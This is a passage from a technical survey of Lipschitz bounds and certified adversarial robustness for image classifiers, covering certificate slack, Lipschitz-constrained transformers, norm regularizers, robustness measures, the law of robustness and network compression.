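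The temperature $\tau$ controls how the loss weights examples by margin. With two classes and no offset, the slope of the loss at margin $m$ is $1/(1+e^{m/\tau})$. At $\tau=1$, the slopes for margins of 0.1 and 1 are 0.475 and 0.269, so training keeps enlarging both margins. At $\tau=0.1$, they are 0.269 and 0.00005, so training concentrates almost entirely on examples that are misclassified or nearly so. Raising the temperature therefore shifts the emphasis from accuracy to radius.

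Chiron and colleagues show that dividing the scores by $\tau$ is equivalent to dividing the permitted Lipschitz constant $L$ by $\tau$, so only one of the two needs tuning. They trained one ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10 with different values of $L$. All perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Limit $L$ | Margin needed for a radius of 36/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | AutoAttack at 0.5 |
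|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 6.4 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 26 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

The bound becomes loose again as the limit rises, even with the same method of constraining the layers. At $L=1$, clean and certified accuracy are 7 points apart, so robust accuracy can exceed certified accuracy by at most 7 points. At $L=128$, almost no images have a certificate at one perturbation size, but the network still classifies a third of the images correctly at a size 3.5 times larger. The log-loss is close to zero at a margin of 10, so minimizing it does little to raise the margin to the 26 required for a certificate.

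Raising the offset increases certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Chiron and colleagues also let training adjust $L$ until the network's predicted probabilities matched its accuracy. With no offset, clean accuracy was 86.6% and certified accuracy was 34.5%. With an offset of 3, they were 76.9% and 63.1%.

Lai and colleagues prove that a small Lipschitz constant limits how well a network can fit a margin loss. In their experiments, no training example had a margin above 2, however strongly the loss rewarded larger margins. Their logit annealing loss therefore gives less weight to examples that already have a comfortable margin. For a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, replacing the ordinary log-loss with this loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

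### Certified accuracy in 2026

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, has the highest certified accuracies here. The CIFAR-10 budgets are small. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps on the 256-level scale, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified accuracy (ℓ2 budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% (36/255), 58.8% (72/255), 43.3% (108/255) |
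| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% (36/255), 68.6% (72/255), 55.8% (108/255) |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% (36/255) |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% (1) |

Without the generated images, which come from a diffusion model, Hu and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall as the CIFAR-10 network grew, a form of overfitting. On ImageNet, larger networks did better even without generated images. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at a budget of 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Of the two ImageNet networks in the table, the one trained for the larger budget of 1 has 16 points lower clean accuracy.

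Hu and colleagues report no attacks in their main results, so the slack is easier to measure on BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from block reflectors. They ran AutoAttack on a version trained without extra data, which has 81.1% clean accuracy.

| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
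| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

The last column gives an upper limit on the slack. The 2018 SDP-NN and LP-NN networks had gaps of 20 and 4 points, respectively, on MNIST under the bounds used to train them.

### How much is slack and how much is lost accuracy

An ordinary ResNet-18 in the experiments of Chiron and colleagues reached 93.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 is 23.1 points lower. Lost clean accuracy accounts for 11.9 of those points, predictions that AutoAttack changes account for 5.0, and slack in the certificate accounts for at most 6.2. At 108/255 the shortfall is 52.6 points, made up of the same 11.9 points of lost clean accuracy, 18.5 points of successful attacks and at most 22.2 points of slack. Slack is therefore a minor part of the shortfall at 36/255 but may be the largest part at 108/255. More data and parameters have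 since recovered much of the lost clean accuracy. LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, although the best unconstrained classifiers exceed 99%.

Adversarial training produces robust networks without certificates. Chiron and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PGD-altered images and measured 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their best Lipschitz-constrained network at that budget reached 76.9% and 53.0%, respectively. Both robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, so the 9-point difference reflects how well each method trains, not slack in a certificate.

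BRONet comes closer to the adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 62.6% at a budget of 108/255 (0.42), about the same as the adversarially trained network's at the somewhat larger budget of 0.5. BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 is only 40.4%, so looseness in the bound may account for most of the gap between its certified accuracy and the empirical accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

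The results are much worse for ℓ∞ attackers. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that Brau and colleagues mention, from a 2024 study, has a robust accuracy of 74% at the standard budget of 8/255. Its training used 300 million generated images. A large BRONet trained without extra data has a robust accuracy of 21.0% at that budget. At 2/255 its robust accuracy is 68.8%, but its certified accuracy is just under 42.5% at the corresponding ℓ2 budget of 0.43. Step 1 of the chain therefore still loosens the bound a lot after training has tightened the other steps. Methods built for ℓ∞ reach a certified accuracy of about 35% at 8/255, with clean accuracy around 50%.

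On ImageNet, the 15.8-point gap between LipNeXt's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at 36/255 includes both slack in the bound and real vulnerability, which can't be separated without attacking the network. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers are usually tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. That budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1, far above either certified budget, so the published results for those classifiers can't be compared with LipNeXt's certified accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy is clearer, since an ordinary ResNet50 with about 26 million parameters classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, 19 points more than LipNeXt with 2 billion.

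A certificate can be loose even when the network is everywhere as steep as the bound permits. For example, a score might fall from 1 to 0.5 with slope 1 and then rise again with slope 1. The certified radius at the starting point is 1, but the score never reaches zero, so there is no boundary to cross. Sorting and absolute values create folds of this kind. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a related source of looseness. A Lipschitz certificate assumes that an attacker can produce every output change up to length $L\delta$, but perturbations within the budget can produce only some of them.

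### Constraining the plain norm product

Special layers may matter less than the literature suggests. Lai and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling the convolutions in the same CIFAR-10 architecture, using the same generated images for each. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Among them, ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their estimated spectral norms reached 78.1%.

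Kuang and colleagues constrain the norm product itself and use an activation that limits how loose that bound can be. Each hidden unit outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input $x$. The squares of their slopes, $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, sum to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change and no unit can be dead.

Pairing sine with cosine also makes biases unnecessary, because $\sin(x+b)=\cos b\,\sin x+\sin b\,\cos x$. In the earlier construction, half of the sine units were shifted by π and cancelled the other half, but the norm product did not reflect this. When the same network is written with sines and cosines, the cancelling weights add up to zero, so the norm product is also zero. A learned positive scale for each unit removes the slack caused by rescaling.

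Training minimizes the loss plus $\mu$ times the norm product. Occasionally, it multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current product to its limit, so $\mu$ doubles when the product is twice the limit. Kuang and colleagues trained networks this way on MNIST for ten limits between 10 and 100 and recorded the training log-loss.

| Limit on $L$ | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU, plain product | Cosine-sine, plain product |
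|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 16.7 | $4.2\times10^{-5}$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $3.2\times10^{-4}$ | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| 27.8 | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

The cosine-sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. The activation matters most when the limit is tight. At a limit of 10, a ReLU network trained on the same norm product had six times the loss of the cosine-sine network. At 100, the ReLU network also had a lower loss than Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL.

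These results only indirectly support the idea that training can remove much of the slack. Kuang and colleagues didn't measure certified accuracy, and every method had a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% at every limit. A training loss of $10^{-8}$ instead of $10^{-7}$ has little practical value on MNIST. Their ordinarily trained MNIST network already had a norm product of 26.78, so the looser limits hardly constrain anything.

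In their second, more demanding experiment, they trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned norm. At all five compression levels, the cosine-sine networks had a reconstruction error 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The specialized layers were at best marginally better than the linear method.

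### Transformers

Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token (the vector that represents a word or image patch) with a weighted average of all tokens, and it calculates the weights from products of tokens.

Two tokens that are single numbers, $x$ and $y$, are enough to see the problem. With all weight matrices set to 1, the new value of the first token is an average of $x$ and $y$ with weights proportional to $e^{x^2}$ and $e^{xy}$. At $x=0$, the slope of this value with respect to $x$ is

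$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{y^2}{4}.$$

For dot-product self-attention on two scalar tokens $x$ and $y$, with no learned projections, the derivative of the first output with respect to $x$ at $x=0$ is 25.5 for $y=10$ and about 2,500 for $y=100$. It grows this fast because $y$ is multiplied in twice. A change in $x$ changes the product $xy$ in proportion to $y$, and the resulting change in weight then multiplies the value $y$. The softmax, which turns the products into weights, does not cause the growth, since *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every ℓp norm.

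One remedy computes the attention weights from the negative squared distance between tokens. In the same example, distant tokens then get almost no weight, and the slope with respect to $x$ never exceeds about 1.3. Luo and colleagues note that the bound no longer depends on the magnitude of the input but still grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer instead uses a scaled cosine similarity. It also replaces layer normalization, whose slope grows without limit as the values in a token become nearly equal. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

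In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the bound finite throughout training. They modified attention and the residual connections, removed layer normalization, and limited the singular values of the weight matrices after every update. The optimizer, Muon, helps because its updates have a known spectral norm, so a fixed correction keeps the singular values below the limit.

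The first tests used small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10. Two networks had the same clean accuracy of about 45%, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other, trained with a standard optimizer and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack at larger budgets. The lower bound did not reduce clean accuracy here, although 45% is low for CIFAR-10.

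Keeping the bound small reduced accuracy much more in language models. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the limits until the bound reached $10^{264}$.

The paper gives no lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant, so we can't tell how much of the $10^{264}$ bound is slack. The network may operate far from the worst case, since its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. But small internal values don't imply small slopes, and a certificate based on $10^{264}$ has no practical use. The bound below 10 is small enough to be useful, but the network that achieved it had little more than half the baseline's accuracy.

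## Choosing regularizers and architectures with a loose bound

Most trained networks have norm products far too large to certify anything. A designer might still use the product to choose between candidates, because computing it takes much less time than attacking every network. This works however loose the bound is, as long as the candidate with the smaller bound is also the more robust one.

### When a loose bound gives the right order

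A bound equals the true robustness gap times the slack factor, so

$$\log(\text{bound})=\log(\text{true gap})+\log(\text{slack}).$$

If all candidates have the same slack, the bound ranks them perfectly, even if that slack is $10^{40}$. Suppose instead that network P has a true gap of 2 and a slack factor of 5, while network Q has a true gap of 3 and a slack factor of 2. Their bounds are 10 and 6, so a designer who trusts the bounds picks Q, the less robust network. In general, if $g$ is the true gap, $s$ is the slack factor and P is the more robust network, the bounds rank the two correctly exactly when

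$$\frac{s_P}{s_Q}<\frac{g_Q}{g_P}.$$

In the example, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 1.5. Slack does no harm when it is larger for the less robust network.

A bound ranks many candidates reliably only if its slack varies less between them than the true gap does. Suppose the logarithms of gap and slack are independent and normally distributed, and the slack's standard deviation is $r$ times that of the gap. The bound then ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(1/r)$, which is 97% for $r=0.1$, 75% for $r=1$, 60% for $r=3$ and 53% for $r=10$. $r$ can easily be large, because rescaling can change the norm product a thousandfold without changing the function.

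The correct order also depends on the attacker. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots robust accuracy against perturbation size for many defences, and some of the curves cross, so the ranking changes with the budget. It also changes with the norm. One classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks ranks first against them but in the bottom half for the other norms. The norm product can't reflect these changes, because for candidates with the same input size, $\delta$ and $\sqrt d$ multiply every bound by the same factor. The bounds therefore give the same order at every budget and for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Wherever two curves cross, that order is wrong on one side of the crossing.

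The choice of attack also affects how classifiers rank by robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranks a large collection of image classifiers under two attack protocols, one of them AutoAttack, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.64. A measure that ranked the classifiers exactly as one protocol does would therefore have a rank correlation of only 0.64 with the other.

### Why a large bound proves nothing

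Upper bounds of 10 for P and 6 for Q mean that P's gap is between 0 and 10 and Q's is between 0 and 6. Two upper bounds can't prove which network is more robust, because both ranges start at zero. Proving that P is more robust requires an upper bound on P's gap that is below a lower bound on Q's, which an attack can provide. If an attack on Q finds a gap of 2.8 and a tighter method lowers P's bound to 2.5, P is more robust. Raghunathan and colleagues had this kind of proof in 2018, when PGD caused more errors in their two norm-regularized networks than any attack could cause in their certified one.

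A norm bound proves robustness only if it is very small. For an input with a margin of 10, a certificate at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires a Lipschitz bound of at most 14. At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, converting to ℓ2 lowers that limit to about 4. A regularizer that reduces the norm product from $10^{27}$ to $10^{20}$ therefore provides no new certificates at these budgets. It may still have made the network more robust, but only an attack can provide evidence of that.

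### How regularizers act on the bound

Regularizers that lower the norm product differ in how they affect a layer's other singular values. The table shows this for the toy matrix, whose singular values are 3 and 2. For the two penalties, it shows the result of one gradient step with step size times penalty strength equal to 0.1.

| Method | How it works | New singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | penalizes $\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ | 2.7 and 1.8 |
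| Spectral-norm penalty | penalizes $\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert_2^2$ | 2.7 and 2 |
| Singular value clipping at 1.5 | lowers every larger singular value to 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Spectral normalization with a cap of 1.5 | divides the whole matrix by $\lVert W\rVert_2/1.5$ | 1.5 and 1 |

The Parseval penalty of Cisse and colleagues instead pushes all singular values towards 1, which raises the small ones.

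Weight decay has a strong effect on the Frobenius product of a deep network. The geometric mean of the squared norms is at most their arithmetic mean, so

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W^k\|_F\;\le\;\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|W^k\|_F^2\Big)^{K/2}.$$

In a ten-layer network, halving the sum of the squared layer norms lowers the limit it places on the product of the norms 32-fold. The bound can therefore improve a lot while the network's function changes little, especially if normalization layers undo the shrinkage.

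### What attacks found

Roth and colleagues tested the spectral-norm penalty on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a 28-layer Wide ResNet. They set its strength so that clean accuracy matched that of an adversarially trained network. The penalty had almost no effect on the singular values of the Jacobian at test images, and the networks were not substantially more robust to a ten-step PGD attack than normally trained ones. A likely reason is that the penalty's gradient depends only on the weights, so the penalty reduces a layer's largest stretch whether or not any image produces a signal in that direction.

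The broadest test of norm regularizers is Liang and Huang's *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and compared three regularizers: weight decay, singular value clipping and their own method, norm decay. Norm decay penalizes the largest column sum (ℓ1) or row sum (ℓ∞) of absolute weights in each layer. For the toy matrix, the ℓ∞ version penalizes only the second row, whose sum is 4, until that sum falls to 3, the sum of the first row. Liang and Huang tried each method at four strengths and ran AutoAttack on every network.

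All the regularized networks had essentially zero robust accuracy at ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so the budget was lowered to 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy at 1/255 for the strongest setting of each method and for the best of all 16 settings.

| Network | No regularizer | Weight decay | Clipping | Norm decay, ℓ1 | Norm decay, ℓ∞ | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
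| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 43.2% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% | 38.2% |
| RegNetX | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% | 34.3% |

The strongest setting lowered robust accuracy in all 16 cases, by 2 to 17 points. It also gave the smallest layer norms, so a designer who ranked a method's four strengths by norm would have put the strongest first, but that network was the least robust of the four in 15 of the 16 cases. Clean accuracy can also mislead. The strongest weight decay raised it by 1 to 2 points in every network while lowering robust accuracy.

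Milder settings gave mixed results. Of the 64 regularized networks, 22 were more robust than the unregularized network of the same type. The largest gain was 6 points, for a ResNet-18 with clipping at 1.5. The paper lists one figure per setting, so gains of a point or two may be noise.

Liang and Huang suggest, without testing it, that limiting the norms removes solutions that are flat around the data, and that the network loses this local flatness to keep its clean accuracy. Alternatively, the regularizers may shrink margins as well as slopes, and the distance to the decision boundary depends on the ratio of the two.

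They also examined two published methods that constrain layers to be orthogonal. In Cisse and colleagues' results, Parseval networks were slightly more robust than ordinary ones in most cases and less robust in some. A network with orthogonal convolutions and sorting activations reached 8.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, against 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. That comparison is harsh, because 1-Lipschitz networks of this kind are designed for much smaller ℓ2 budgets.

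### Robust networks with large norms

Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three forms of adversarial training and calculated the ℓ∞ norm of every layer. The norms were about the same as in normally trained networks or larger, and clearly larger in the ResNet and the SENet. These are row sums, not spectral norms, and the paper compares distributions of layer norms without multiplying them. The result still contradicts the usual expectation that robust networks have small norms, because the row sum is the natural layer norm for an ℓ∞ attacker.

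The expectation assumes that large layer norms give a large global Lipschitz constant, that a large global constant gives a large local constant near the data, and that a large local constant lets an attacker change predictions. Liang and Huang prove that the first two steps can fail. A ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0, as in the dead-neuron example of Kuang and colleagues. And if any two inputs from different classes are more than $2\delta$ apart, then for every number $\xi$ there is a network that classifies all inputs correctly under any attack of size $\delta$ and has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\xi$.

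The one-input classifier from an earlier section makes the second result plausible. Making its steep stretch a thousand times narrower raises the classifier's constant from 50 to 50,000, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 still cannot reach that stretch.

The theorem only proves that such networks exist, not that training finds them. The measured layer norms are better evidence on that point, and there is similar evidence for spectral norms. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study the robust generalization gap, which is the error under attack on test images minus the error under attack on training images. This is a different quantity from the robustness gap, which compares attacked with clean inputs. Up to a constant factor and a small extra term, they bound it by

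$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\delta)^2K^2h\ln(Kh)\,\Phi}{\gamma^2n}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W^k\|_2^2\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\|W^k\|_F^2}{\|W^k\|_2^2}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest length of an input, $h$ the width, $n$ the number of training examples and $\gamma$ a margin that the training images must keep under attack. The factor $\Phi$ is the squared norm product times the sum of the layers' stable ranks. Without an attacker ($\delta=0$), the formula becomes a known bound on the ordinary generalization gap. Xiao and colleagues evaluated both bounds on VGG-19 networks.

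| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap, normal training | 1.1% | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| Bound | $1.3\times10^4$ | $1.3\times10^9$ | $3.4\times10^{11}$ |
| Robust gap, adversarial training | 9.7% | 51.4% | 78.8% |
| Bound | $3.2\times10^4$ | $6.0\times10^{10}$ | $1.7\times10^{13}$ |

These bounds exceed 100%, the largest possible gap, so they guarantee nothing, and Xiao and colleagues call such bounds excessively large in practice. But the bounds correctly rank 13 of the 15 pairs of gaps in the table. The slack varies by seven orders of magnitude, but it tends to be larger where the gap is larger, which helps the ranking. Differences between datasets probably explain much of this success, since harder datasets produce both larger gaps and larger norms.

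The same numbers are misleading as a measure of adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10, the bound is 45 times larger for the adversarially trained network, even though that network is the one that resists attacks. Some of the difference may come from smaller margins under attack, but Xiao and colleagues report that $\Phi$ itself is significantly larger after adversarial training.

### Where control of operator norms helps

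The best evidence for norm control comes from combining it with adversarial training. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, cap the spectral norm of every layer at $\beta$ by replacing $W$ with $W/\max(1,\|W\|_2/\beta)$ during training. They chose $\beta$ from a few values by accuracy on 500 held-out images. The table shows accuracy under a 15-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, for networks trained against the same attack with an ℓ2 budget of 5% of the average input norm.

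| Network | Training images, no cap | Test images, no cap | Training images, cap | Test images, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 57% | 36% | 55% | 46% |
| Two hidden layers | 93% | 35% | 66% | 48% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| Inception | 99% | 53% | 100% | 58% |
| ResNet | 99% | 49% | 100% | 55% |

Across 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, the cap never lowered test accuracy. This result is less impressive because the selection procedure could also choose no cap, and did so three times.

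The networks without a cap also had no other regularizer. In a comparison on AlexNet under the PGD attack, accuracy on held-out images was 48% with no regularizer, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalization, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the cap. Weight decay achieved more than half of the cap's gain at a single strength that Farnia and colleagues did not tune.

A further test suggests that the operator norm itself matters. An older method normalizes the convolution's kernel, rearranged as a matrix, instead of the convolution. With $\beta=1.6$, it left the true norms of AlexNet's two convolutional layers at 7.7 and 7.5, and accuracy under attack on held-out images was 55%, compared with 60% for the newer method. The comparison slightly favours the newer method because 1.6 was its best value of $\beta$.

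These results and those of Liang and Huang are mostly compatible. Farnia and colleagues started from networks that adversarial training had made robust on the training images, and the cap helped that robustness carry over to test images, whereas Liang and Huang's networks had little robustness to carry over. The two papers disagree only about normal training, where Farnia and colleagues found that the cap made AlexNet somewhat more robust. This disagreement is small, because Farnia and colleagues used attacks weaker than AutoAttack, and a moderate cap also helped Liang and Huang's ResNet-18.

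Roth and colleagues got a much larger effect by penalizing the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image instead of the norms of the layers. The resulting networks were as robust to PGD as adversarially trained ones. Their theory explains this by showing that adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing the Jacobian's operator norm at the data, under the conditions that make PGD coincide with the power method. In practice the two methods agreed for perturbations up to the full training budget, because both made the networks almost linear within it.

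Both methods also enlarged the regions around images in which the on/off pattern stays the same, but not those around random points far from the data. If a network becomes flatter only near images, its norm product need not fall. The Jacobian penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training and several times as much as the penalty on layer norms.

### Comparing depths and widths

The norm product misleads most easily when networks differ in depth. If one network has ten perfectly aligned linear layers and another has twenty wide Gaussian layers, all with spectral norm 2, their norm products are 1,024 and about a million. Their true Lipschitz constants are 1,024 and 7.5, so the network with the smaller bound is 137 times more sensitive.

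Farnia and colleagues found that measured robustness did not fall with depth. Without a cap on the layers' spectral norms, accuracy under attack was 36% with one hidden layer, 35% with two, and about 50% for AlexNet, Inception and ResNet. The deeper networks are also more accurate on clean images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Still, accuracy under attack varied by only about 15 percentage points across very different architectures, while the norm product of an ordinary network can change by tens of orders of magnitude with depth.

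Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested norm-based measures on a much larger scale. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture (ResNet-18 and two Wide ResNets), the training method and six other settings. They scored each measure by how well it ranks the networks by robust generalization gap, measured with 10-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The score is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Guessing gives 0, and a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that about 68% of pairs are in the right order.

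| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Only the architecture differs | Only the training method differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Path-norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | n/a | 0.05 | n/a |

The Frobenius product is always a looser bound on the Lipschitz constant than the spectral product, but it ranks these networks better. A tighter bound is therefore not necessarily a better guide. Both products are nearly useless for choosing an architecture. The figures in the last two columns are averages over many small comparisons, with standard deviations of 0.39 to 0.59, so a measure that works on average can easily fail in a particular case.

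Even the better figures need care because they concern the robust generalization gap, which is zero for a network that fails on every attacked image in both training and testing. Normal training, one of the four training methods, tends to produce such networks. The correlation of 0.48 may therefore partly reflect that adversarially trained networks have both larger norms and larger gaps. A designer who relied on this correlation to choose the smallest Frobenius product could end up with the least robust network.

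Measures that use attacked training images did far better. The average loss on those images had a $\tau$ of −0.78, so the networks that fitted them best usually had the largest drop in performance from training to test images. But computing this measure already requires attacking the network, so a designer could attack it on held-out images instead.

Results for ordinary generalization are no more encouraging. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluates 24 measures in 1.6 million ranking comparisons and finds none that ranks networks reliably in every setting, although some work in most. Averaging over settings hides these failures, which is a problem for a designer who faces only one.

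Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine the Frobenius norm with the curvature of the loss:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W^k\|_F^2\;\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)},$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights of layer $k$. Like the norm product, the index stays the same if one multiplies a whole layer by $c$ and divides the next by $c$, but rescaling the units of a layer unequally still changes it. Xu and Zhang find a strong correlation with the robust generalization gap during adversarial training, and they improved robustness by adjusting the learning rate according to the index. The index is not a strict bound, since its derivation drops some terms and approximates others. It also needs data and second derivatives, so it loses the norm product's main advantage of depending on the weights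 alone.

### The law of robustness

Theory gives a reason to expect that larger networks can be more robust. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, consider $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, each with a random label of 1 or −1. They conjecture that any network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

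$$\sqrt{\frac nk}.$$

About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit the labels of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, but the network's Lipschitz constant is then at least about $\sqrt d$. Keeping that constant from growing with $n$ or $d$ takes about $n$ neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, could be fit by about 16 neurons with a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, or by 50,000 neurons with a Lipschitz constant near 1. Real images and labels are not random, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the trade-off.

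Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when $n$ is about as large as $d$. In their experiments with about $n$ neurons, the steepest slope stayed roughly constant as $d$ grew, while with about $10n/d$ neurons it grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d$. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general version that covers deeper networks with weights of moderate size and gives a lower limit on the steepest slope of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for $p$ parameters.

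The 2020 paper also proves a version of the law in which an upper bound based on the spectral norm of the weights replaces the Lipschitz constant. Any small network that fits such data must therefore have a large spectral-norm bound. This does not show that the network is sensitive, because its Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than the bound.

Nor does a large norm product count against a large network. For $n$ neurons, Bubeck and colleagues give the explicit solution

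$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9),$$

where $x_i$ is a data point and $y_i$ its label. Each neuron responds only to inputs close to its own data point, and at that point it outputs exactly the right label. The points are so far apart that no input on the sphere turns on two neurons, so the slope there is never above 10. The norm product is about $10\sqrt n\,(1+\sqrt{n/d})$, or roughly 11,000 for the CIFAR-10 numbers. A network with 16 neurons and a constant of 55 would look better on paper if its norm product were anywhere below 11,000.

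## What norm bounds predict about compressed networks

Across different depths and architectures, the norm product ranked networks little better than chance. It could do better on networks that share an architecture and differ in only one property. Compression produces such networks, and engineers often compress a network before they run it on a phone or serve it to many users. Barsbey and colleagues derive a norm bound for this case and use attacks to test its main prediction, that the concentration of weight that makes a network easy to compress also makes it easier to fool.

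### Neurons and singular values

A layer is easy to compress if a few of its parts account for most of its magnitude. In neuron compressibility, those parts are rows of the weight matrix, each holding the incoming weights of one hidden unit, so deleting the small rows removes whole units. In spectral compressibility, the parts are singular values. An engineer keeps the $k$ largest and stores the layer as two thin matrices. For a layer with 784 inputs, 300 units and $k=10$, that takes 10,840 numbers instead of 235,200.

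Two further quantities describe how concentrated the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_h$ are:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma_{k+1}+\dots+\sigma_h}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_h},\qquad \beta=1-\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1}.$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the share of the total that compression to $k$ values discards. The spread $\beta$ measures how unequal the $k$ dominant values are. Barsbey and colleagues illustrate the difference with the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1). At $k=2$, both have a remainder of 1/7, so they are equally compressible. Their spreads are 0.8 and 0, because the two largest values are unequal in the first list and equal in the second.

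### The theorem for one layer

The bound on a layer's spectral norm takes two steps. The $k$ largest singular values add up to $1-\varepsilon$ of the total, and each of them is at least $(1-\beta)\sigma_1$. Therefore $k(1-\beta)\sigma_1$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$ times the total. The total is at most $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Together,

$$\|W\|_2\;\le\;\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F .$$

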